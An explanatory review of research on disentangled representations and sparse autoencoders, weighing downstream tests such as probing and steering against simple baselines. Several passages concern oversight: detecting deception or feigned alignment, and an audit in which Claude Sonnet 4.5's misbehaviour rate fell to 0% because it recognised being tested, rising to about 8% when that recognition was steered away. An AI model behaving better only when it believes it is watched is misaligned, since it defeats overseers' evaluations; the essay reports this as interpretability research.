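# Do disentangled and monosemantic representations help in practice? The evidence from downstream tests

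## What the two goals are and how a downstream test works

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers at each layer. Researchers call the numbers activations and the list a representation. A single number often means little on its own, because a property such as the colour of an object or the language of a sentence affects many numbers, and each number responds to many properties. Two research programmes have tried to build or find representations in which each number stands for one property. Research on disentanglement developed in the 2010s around models of images. More recent work on language models aims for monosemanticity, mainly using sparse autoencoders.

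People in both programmes expected the separation to bring practical gains. They hoped disentanglement would, among other things, help models learn a task from fewer labelled examples and ignore irrelevant properties of the input. The hopes for monosemanticity include watching a model for a particular concept and changing its behaviour in predictable ways. A downstream test checks such a hope directly by using the representation for a further task and comparing its performance with that of a simpler method.

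### Disentanglement

Suppose a data set contains small pictures, each showing one object on a plain background. The object is a square, a circle or a heart, it is red, green or blue, and its horizontal position varies. Shape, colour and position are the factors of variation, the properties that vary independently across the data. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 colour values, but three numbers describe it completely. In a disentangled representation, each factor has its own dimension or small group of dimensions, so sliding the heart to the right changes only the position dimension. This definition suits synthetic pictures better than photographs. Kim and Mnih (2018), who use it in *Disentangling by Factorising*, acknowledge that it is simplistic because it does not allow for factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy.

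The usual starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, often of ten numbers, each with some random noise around it, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here z is the code, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for picture x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution whose dimensions are independent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A β-VAE sets β higher, which pulls the codes more strongly towards the reference distribution and so encourages their dimensions to be independent too.

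The price is a worse reconstruction, and Kim and Mnih explain where it comes from. Averaged over the data, the KL term is a sum of two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The penalty that β multiplies in a β-VAE has two parts. The first is the information that the code holds about the picture. The second measures how far the codes of the whole data set, taken together, are from the reference distribution, and penalising it encourages independence. A larger β penalises both parts more heavily. FactorVAE therefore keeps β at 1 and adds a separate penalty on the total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. But zero total correlation does not guarantee a useful code, because a code of pure noise also has zero total correlation and contains nothing about the picture.

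Researchers can measure whether the penalty worked only on pictures whose factors they already know, and they use several different scores to do it. For Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score, the tester generates a batch of pictures that share one factor, such as colour, and differ at random in everything else. The tester then encodes the pictures and finds the dimension that varies least across the batch relative to its usual spread. If one dimension carries only colour, it will not vary. After thousands of batches, each with one factor held fixed, the tester links each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is the share of new batches for which this link gives the right factor.

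The DCI score takes its name from disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the formulas. The tester trains a predictor for every factor and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. For a single dimension these contributions, scaled to add up to 1, form a distribution P over the K factors, and the dimension's disentanglement is

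1 − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P log P, with logarithms to base K

With two factors, a dimension that matters only for colour scores 1, one that matters equally for colour and position scores 0, and one with a 90/10 split scores about 0.53. The overall score is an average weighted by each dimension's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to how each factor is spread across dimensions, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

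*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, the tester finds the two dimensions with the most mutual information with it, subtracts the smaller value from the larger, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty. If the best dimension removes 90% of the uncertainty about colour and the next best removes 10%, the gap for colour is 0.8. If the top two remove 50% each, the gap is 0. The score is the average gap over all factors.

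Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) say in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* that the FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement scores mainly measure whether each dimension carries only one factor, while MIG mainly measures whether each factor sits in only one dimension. Neither property determines how useful a code is. For example, a code might have two dimensions, a = colour + position and b = colour − position. Both dimensions matter equally for both factors, so its DCI disentanglement is 0, the worst possible score. Yet (a + b)/2 gives the colour exactly, and (a − b)/2 gives the position. Eastwood and colleagues make the general point that a code that mixes the factors linearly and evenly can score 0 even though a linear predictor recovers every factor perfectly. Separating the factors can therefore help with a task only if the learner cannot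 easily undo such a mixture, perhaps because it has seen too few examples.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent factors can always be remixed, in infinitely many ways, so that every new dimension depends on every old factor while the distribution of the pictures stays the same. A method that learns only from unlabelled pictures therefore cannot tell the separated version from the mixed one, unless assumptions built into the model happen to match the structure of the data.

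### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Nobody can write down a short list of factors for text. Language models contain information about people whose names come up less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about many other equally rare things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network could store so many concepts in a layer of limited size. It assumes that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because one active concept looks like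 slight activity in its neighbours. This interference is a small problem when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at any one time.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that rare concepts are the likely candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

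A neuron is one axis of this space, and five directions cannot all line up with two axes. Each neuron therefore partly aligns with several directions and responds to several concepts, which makes it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A monosemantic feature is a unit or direction that responds to only one human-recognisable concept.

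Superposition may cause polysemantic neurons, but the two are different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition could not occur and still found neurons with several meanings. They explain this with a network that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the correct token for A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the ambiguous neuron because its loss is lower. Superposition is still a conjecture for large language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the field's core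 hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, one can look for the directions after the fact, in a model that already exists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for this, and according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) it needs nothing but unlabelled activations. Researchers run a language model over a large amount of text, save the vector of activations x at one layer for every token, and train a second network to rebuild x from a few active units chosen out of a very large set. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give, with the symbols slightly simplified:

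z = ReLU( E(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The encoder E multiplies the activations by learned weights, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The entries of z are the latents, most of which are zero for each token. The decoder D rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per active latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The offsets b and c are also learned. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty weighted by λ.

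In an invented example, a layer with two neurons stores three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: Korean text as (0.5, 0.87), citations as (0.5, −0.87) and web requests as (−1, 0). The first neuron has the value 0.5 for both Korean text and citations, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. An SAE with three latents uses these directions in both its encoder and decoder, with no offsets and λ = 0.1. A token with Korean text at strength 2 gives x = (1, 1.73). The encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 1.73). The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

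Suppose next that the token also contains a citation at strength 1, which gives x = (1.5, 0.87). The code (2, 1, 0) rebuilds this exactly, and so does (3, 2, 1), because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the first has a lower penalty, 0.3 compared with 0.6. This encoder finds neither code, because its products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It returns (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the citation and has a loss of 0.90. Sparse concepts rarely occur together, so this kind of error is rare, and training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce it. A slower search for the best code would do better here, but Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because they feared that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot use.

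Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Their version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Another common version, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it. Its penalty applies to the number of active latents instead of their size. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs. None of these versions has a term for meaning in its loss, so a latent may match a concept, a fragment of one, or nothing that a person would recognise.

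This is a different problem from disentangling pictures. Every picture in the earlier example has a colour and a position, there are only a few such factors, and the tester knows them all. In text, a concept such as Korean is usually absent, and the full list of concepts is unknown and probably longer than the list of dimensions. Disentanglement often assumes that a few important variables account for the data. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of its trouble, because a generative model of images might also rely on many rare features that matter only collectively. The methods also differ, since the VAE penalties shape a model while it learns and an SAE leaves the model unchanged. DCI and MIG cannot be used to score a language model because they require the true factors, which are unknown.

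### Probes and steering

Most tests of SAEs involve either detecting a concept or producing one. The standard tool for detection is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train directly on the activations using labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability. Barez and colleagues trace the method's popularity to work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether properties such as sentence length or syntactic category could be read from a layer. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only a few neurons or latents. Gao and colleagues limited each probe to one latent. For each of 61 labelled yes/no tasks, they fitted a probe to every latent separately and kept the best one.

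Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows. Each latent is a weighted sum with a threshold, like a probe, but nobody chose what it would detect. The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information about a text that the activations lack. If they help a classifier, it is because of how they represent that information. Perhaps a few clean latents let the classifier learn from fewer examples, or make it less likely to pick up a misleading pattern.

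Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. With an SAE, the researcher picks a latent f, sets it to a chosen value α, and passes the edited activations on to the next layer. Jørgensen and Hansen, like most others, first record the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild and add it back after the edit. The arithmetic then reduces to

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

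where z_f is the latent's original value and d_f its direction in the dictionary. In the invented example, raising the citation latent from 0 to 1 on a token of pure Korean text moves the activations from (1, 1.73) to (1.5, 0.87). Without the correction, the edit would also replace the model's activations with an imperfect copy, and any change in the output might come from the copying. Steering does not need an SAE, however. A researcher with labelled examples can subtract the average activations without a concept from the average with it and add the resulting direction, or can leave the activations alone and write an instruction in the prompt.

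### What makes a downstream test fair

A downstream test needs a task that someone could state without mentioning interpretability. Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared how quickly networks learned to solve visual puzzles, like those in intelligence tests, from more and less disentangled codes. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver has to work out which factors stay constant along each row to choose the right picture from six candidates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the simpler task of predicting each factor's value after training on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, with 5,000 others for the test. A weakness of this task is that it is closer to the disentanglement scores themselves. Computing DCI, for example, already involves training a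 predictor for each factor, so a good score and a good result may both reflect information that is easy to extract, whether or not it is well separated. Van Steenkiste and colleagues raise this worry about the earlier evidence.

The choice of baseline, the simpler method that the new one has to beat, matters at least as much. Gao and colleagues found that their best single latents outperformed the best single channels of the model's raw activations. This is a reasonable check on whether the SAE found better axes than the model's own, but it doesn't justify using an SAE for detection, because anyone with labels can train a linear probe on all the channels at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls for comparing SAEs with such probes when the target is known, and for giving both methods the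 same information. If one method gets more labels or more careful tuning, the result reflects that advantage rather than the quality of the method.

A downstream test should at minimum use held-out data, which played no part in training. With SAEs, selecting latents has to count as training too, because among millions of latents a few will fit any small labelled set by luck. But ordinary held-out data still share the quirks of the training data. Suppose most of the negative reviews in a collection of film reviews come from one website with its own layout. A classifier that has learned the layout does well on held-out reviews from the same collection and fails on reviews from elsewhere. The layout is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but is unrelated to what the label means. Only out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data,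 will expose it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence about prediction accordingly. They count a correlation on the training data as weak evidence and held-out performance against a relevant baseline as moderate. Stronger evidence also requires tests of generalisation, matched supervision and checks for leakage between training and test data. For steering, they want side effects measured as well, since an edit can produce the desired topic but ruin the grammar.

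Most of the numbers in papers on either programme come from proxy measures rather than downstream tests. These proxies include disentanglement scores, an SAE's reconstruction error, the number of its active latents, and ratings of how easily people or other models can describe those latents. Developers need such measures because they are easy to compute and can be used to guide training. But Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that was satisfactory. Gao and colleagues show that reconstruction and sparsity can mislead. An SAE with infinitely many latents could give every possible activation vector its own latent and reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, yet reveal no structure.

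In a less extreme case from the same paper, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as an ordinary language model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The result looked excellent on a common measure, because the reconstruction did 98.2% less damage to GPT-4's predictions than replacing the activations with zeros. But zeroing a layer is so destructive that almost any replacement looks good by comparison.

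## Four views of what separated features are worth

Researchers who accept the same test results still disagree about whether separated features are worth having, mainly because they want them for different things. Some think separated features are a good format for any task. Others ask only whether they beat simpler methods. A third group values SAEs only for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a fourth hopes to use them to check a model's reasoning when nothing in its behaviour looks wrong.

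### Separation as a general-purpose format

Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent made the classic case for disentanglement in a 2013 review of representation learning. They argued that someone who builds a representation before knowing how people will use it cannot tell which factors will matter, so the safest course is to keep nearly all the information and separate the factors. Each later user can then pick out the relevant ones. Irina Higgins and colleagues, who introduced the β-VAE in 2017, also hoped that separated factors would help a system apply what it had learned to new situations.

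On this view, a learner should need fewer labelled examples when features are separated. Suppose a representation has 100 independent on/off dimensions, each on half the time, and the label copies one of them. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong dimensions, so after ten examples there is less than a 10% chance that any wrong one still fits. If every dimension instead mixes all 100 properties, a linear learner has to estimate 100 weights and will usually need many more examples. Separation should also make it easier to isolate a sensitive attribute. If gender has its own dimension, a developer can delete that dimension before training a model to screen job applications. A system that has learned colour and shape on separate dimensions should also handle a blue heart even if it has seen only blue squares and red hearts.

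These predictions require the label to depend on only a few factors and the representation to have separated those factors, conditions that may not hold. Deleting the gender dimension achieves little if other dimensions, such as height or occupation, still reveal gender.

Researchers hoped for more from SAEs. In March 2025 Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, copied a discussion about SAEs from X to the AI Alignment Forum. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled there that researchers had originally wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had anticipated, represent each one crisply and, ideally, decompose a model's activations completely.

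A complete decomposition would allow a new kind of safety check, called enumerative safety. Researchers would list every latent, have a language model describe each one, and search the descriptions for dangerous concepts such as an intention to deceive. They could then monitor any matching latents while the model runs or, if there were none, conclude that the model has no such intention. Marks came to think that many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs because they saw them as a step towards enumerative safety.

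The plan requires an SAE to give a complete list of latents, because one good latent can show that a model represents deception, but only a complete list can show that it doesn't. Each latent also has to fire whenever its concept is present, and its description has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to the same DeepMind team as Nanda, wrote in March 2025 that current SAEs were far from meeting these requirements. Small activations often made no sense to people. Some latents also suffered from absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples of that concept because a more specific latent fires instead. The team was also unsure whether a model has a single true set of concepts to find.

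Google DeepMind's later statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), reports that the reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so at least part of the error consists of missing concepts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of concepts, but it matters much less to someone who wants a few clean features for a particular task.

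### Performance against simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) look to practical tasks for evidence that SAEs work, because a language model's true concepts are unknown. They reason that SAEs should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake if they improve our understanding of models. The researchers found three positive cases, each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality. They knew of only two negative results, so the question was still open.

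Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing and looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. These included very few training examples, one class far rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all of them, a linear probe has to set thousands of weights from unreliable evidence. They expected that a probe using a small set of meaningful latents would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

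Their main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. The practitioner sets aside some labelled examples as validation data, tries every method, and picks the one that does best on them. Performance is measured in AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

gain = test AUROC of the method picked from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method picked from baselines alone

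The gain can be negative. Suppose the SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If their test scores are 0.88 and 0.90, adding the SAE probe as an option has lowered the test score by 0.02. SAEs get credit in this comparison for tasks on which they help, but researchers can't choose the winner after seeing the test results.

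Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAEs across 113 tasks. SAEs also looked promising at first for finding faults in data sets and detecting properties spread over several tokens, but in both cases the advantage disappeared once the researchers built a better baseline.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research, at least for now. They had reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Even a result close to the baseline would have encouraged them if the SAE had reached it in a different way.

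Smith and colleagues got a negative result for SAEs in their own experiment on detecting harmful requests, but they say that this alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). SAEs had rarely beaten proper baselines, and the successes tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming). Smith and colleagues could learn little from any single failure, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not be so hard to find.

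That last argument, from a long run of failures, is weak if researchers kept trying the wrong kind of task. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and SAE probes had helped them find spurious correlations in their own data. They also found it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. One recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, had already made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the loss. They would return to the subject if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They objected to how much effort the field was putting into SAEs, which they thought only a transformative technique would have justified.

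By December 2025 the team had turned this reasoning into a general policy. Google DeepMind now advises researchers to choose a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal, and to try simple methods such as prompting and probing before developing complicated ones. The team acknowledges that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on designs that lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible.

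Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda's team says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier.

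A reader objected to the policy, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work and that demanding early results steers people away from important discoveries. The Google DeepMind team concedes that open-ended science may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team defends its policy as advice for the next researcher to join the field, because it thinks most people in the field already prefer curiosity-driven work.

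### Discovery of concepts nobody specified

According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher named the concept beforehand. A detector has to tell whether a text mentions dogs, for example, or a steering method has to make a model less sycophantic. SAEs have done well in tasks where the concept is the output rather than an input, such as finding which qualities of a headline attract readers. The answer may be something as familiar as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance.

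Peng and colleagues explain why we might expect this pattern. A researcher with labels for a concept can probe the activations directly and avoid the information loss an SAE introduces. Prompting works well for making a model talk about something because developers train models to follow instructions. Neither method helps someone who can't yet name the concept. An SAE gives that person a list of candidate concepts short enough to search but long enough to include unexpected ones.

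For headlines, researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent each headline's text and keep the latents that best predict how many people clicked. A language model then compares headlines that activate each latent strongly with ones that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researchers can then test it without the SAE by labelling headlines for that concept directly.

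Because of this last step, a latent can be useful for discovery even if it is too inaccurate to use as a detector. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would miss the other half as a detector, but it may still suggest the right hypothesis, which researchers can then check against the direct labels. Peng and colleagues therefore predict that SAEs will be most useful where people lack a theory or want to go beyond the one they have, such as when looking for a language model's biases or for signs in medical notes that predict a patient's outcome.

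The division is not strict, and it is best read as a claim about where SAEs have an advantage. Peng and colleagues themselves mention a growing number of good results with known concepts, particularly when cost matters. Google DeepMind cites an SAE-based detector of personal information that seemed better than the alternatives overall, though it did worse than them on English-only data.

SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with other discovery methods. A comment from the DeepMind side, below Smith and colleagues' post, likened SAEs to clustering and other methods for finding groups in unlabelled data. These methods are good for a first look, but they often draw boundaries in inconvenient places, and a method that uses labels usually works better once someone has a definite hypothesis. The commenter was unsure whether SAEs generated better hypotheses than techniques that don't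 need access to a model's activations or training that takes a lot of compute.

Google DeepMind came to much the same view of the facts a few months later. It called SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommended building a labelled data set whenever there is a clear thing to study. The remaining disagreement is about how much such discovery matters. Peng and colleagues see a wide range of neglected uses in social science and health research as well as in AI. Someone who cares mostly about controlling known behaviours in language models could accept their whole argument and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

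### Oversight when no data isolate the problem

Marks thinks that comparing classifiers was a poor test from the start. In the exchange on X, Nanda had argued that a complete and crisp decomposition should have led to better detection on unfamiliar data. Marks disagreed. He expected that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand.

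A sparse probe adds the assumption that a classifier works better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. Harmful intent might be a mixture of dozens of concepts, and then a probe restricted to a few would do badly no matter how accurate those concepts were. Marks thought the experiments were worth doing, but that they showed the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been no strong reason to expect it to help.

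A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued that the model's concept of harmful intent may match the human one in most cases but not all. An SAE might find the model's version, while an ordinary probe is fitted to human labels. The probe would then score higher on a test that uses those labels, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing how well each method predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

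Nanda disagreed with Marks. He replied that if SAEs are to be justified by their practical use, they have to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse performance than a linear probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that the experiment was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind.

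In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025), Marks explains that fairer tasks are those where developers can't collect the right examples or can't judge them, because interpretability has a better chance there. Standard machine learning is very good at fixing problems that people can see in a model's inputs and outputs, so interpretability is unlikely to beat it on those. If a model flatters its users, for example, developers can collect examples, mark the bad answers and train the model to avoid them.

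*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* gives the example of a pneumonia classifier. All the X-rays of sick patients come from hospital A, and all the healthy ones come from hospital B. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and researchers can't detect this mistake from the data. Collecting data that separates the two might require moving sick patients between hospitals. A harder case is a model that outputs what people already believe instead of its own conclusions. Researchers can test it on questions where the two might differ, but they can't tell which one it has given.

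In such cases Marks proposes judging a model by the computation it performs, which he calls cognitive oversight. If researchers could see that the pneumonia classifier relied on a feature for hospital equipment, they could remove that feature without any X-rays of healthy patients from hospital A. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest lies in cognitive oversight. He also doubts that the understanding has to be complete. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

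Marks's best evidence was weaker than he had thought. In 2024 he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of professions, without data that separated gender from profession. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text worked about as well. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025), Marks admits that until someone finds a task on which word deletion fails and his method succeeds, the method may be little more than an elaborate form of word deletion. The argument for cognitive oversight still holds, but so far it has little evidence behind it. Another commenter, replying to Marks, doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

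Marks told Nanda in the exchange that when a simple baseline beats SAEs without using any understanding of the model, the result should lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. By Marks's definition, a linear probe used only as a classifier is such a baseline. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

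### Where the people and laboratories stand in late 2026

Both large laboratories in this debate have moved away from complete decomposition. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. DeepMind has kept SAEs available as a tool, and in late December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs.

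Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Until recently, the team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the strongest simple baselines. As it becomes less informative, the prospects improve for the kind of oversight Marks wants, whether or not SAEs turn out to be the right tool.

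Marks and Kantamneni drew different lessons from the probing results but now work on the same project at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector, a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Like an SAE, the method needs no labels and can reveal concepts nobody asked about, but it has no fixed dictionary.

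A different challenge comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without an SAE. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. They suggest that about 90% of these cases have one main function. Only 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a human rater could not make sense of the median neuron in their small model.

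Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity an auditor includes. They also measure how easily people can describe neurons, which is a proxy rather than a practical result. Thomas McGrath, who had defended unsupervised methods in the exchange on X, co-wrote the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). If they are right, a language model's own neurons become a much stronger baseline for SAEs, because they need no training and reproduce the model's activations exactly.

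### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about priorities, but experiments can settle others. For example, Nanda suspects that the gap between SAE probes and linear probes exists because the SAEs missed the relevant concepts, while Marks thinks a gap might remain even with a perfect SAE. Researchers could test these explanations on artificial data with known concepts, where they could give the sparse probe a perfect dictionary and see whether the gap remains.

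Letting people choose latents by their meaning would also help, and Marks accepts this use of SAEs as a fair test. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks with shifted test data. A language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of the tasks, a probe using only the top-ranked latent beat one using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC. These small gains suggest that human-readable descriptions carry some useful information that the training data lack.

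The case for discovery depends on whether SAEs find things that simpler searches would miss. Marks mentions an exercise in which his team looked for a model's hidden goal, and a simple search of the training data by meaning was a good baseline. The case for cognitive oversight depends on how often developers cannot obtain data that isolate a problem, and on whether an SAE can then find the unwanted part of the computation. The oldest hope, that separated features are a good format for any task, depends on whether a learner with few labels does better with separated factors than with the same information in mixed form.

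## Whether disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples needed

Labelled examples cost money, so a representation that let a model learn from fewer of them would be useful even if nobody could interpret it. Learning theory describes fairly precisely when separated features should have this effect, which depends as much on the learner as on the representation.

### Which learners can benefit

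Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied tasks in which only a few of many inputs matter. He compared two versions of logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. Both look for weights that fit the training labels while keeping a penalty small:

L1 penalty = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

L2 penalty = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

The L1 penalty tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the learner uses only a few inputs. Ng proved that the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, if the number of relevant inputs and the size of their weights stay the same. In the earlier example, ten examples were enough to find which of 100 on/off dimensions the label copied. With 10,000 dimensions, 17 examples give the same assurance, because each one roughly halves the number of wrong dimensions that still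 fit.

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant, which means its predictions stay the same if all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. For example, suppose a code holds colour c and position p, and the learned weights are (2, 0), which give the score 2c. Rotating the code by 45 degrees produces a = (c − p)/√2 and b = (c + p)/√2. The weights (√2, √2) now give √2·a + √2·b = 2c, the same score for every picture, and the L2 penalty is 4 in both cases, so it favours neither code. The L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.83, so it favours the original code.

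A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions if all its training and test inputs are rotated together, so it cannot exploit the fact that a label depends on only one axis. Ng proved that for every such learner there is a task with n inputs, in which the label is 1 whenever the first input exceeds a threshold, that requires a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε to reach an error rate of ε.

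A rough calculation shows how bad this can be. L2 logistic regression always builds its weights as a weighted sum of the training inputs. With 100 random examples in 1,000 dimensions, such sums cover only a tenth of the dimensions, and the best of them typically has a cosine of √(100/1,000), or 0.32, with the correct direction, which is an angle of 72 degrees. If the inputs spread equally in all directions, a linear classifier that is off by 72 degrees gets 72/180, or 40%, of new cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. In Ng's simulation, with 100 examples and one relevant input, the L2 learner's error quickly approached 50% as he added irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 1,000. The L1 learner's error hardly changed.

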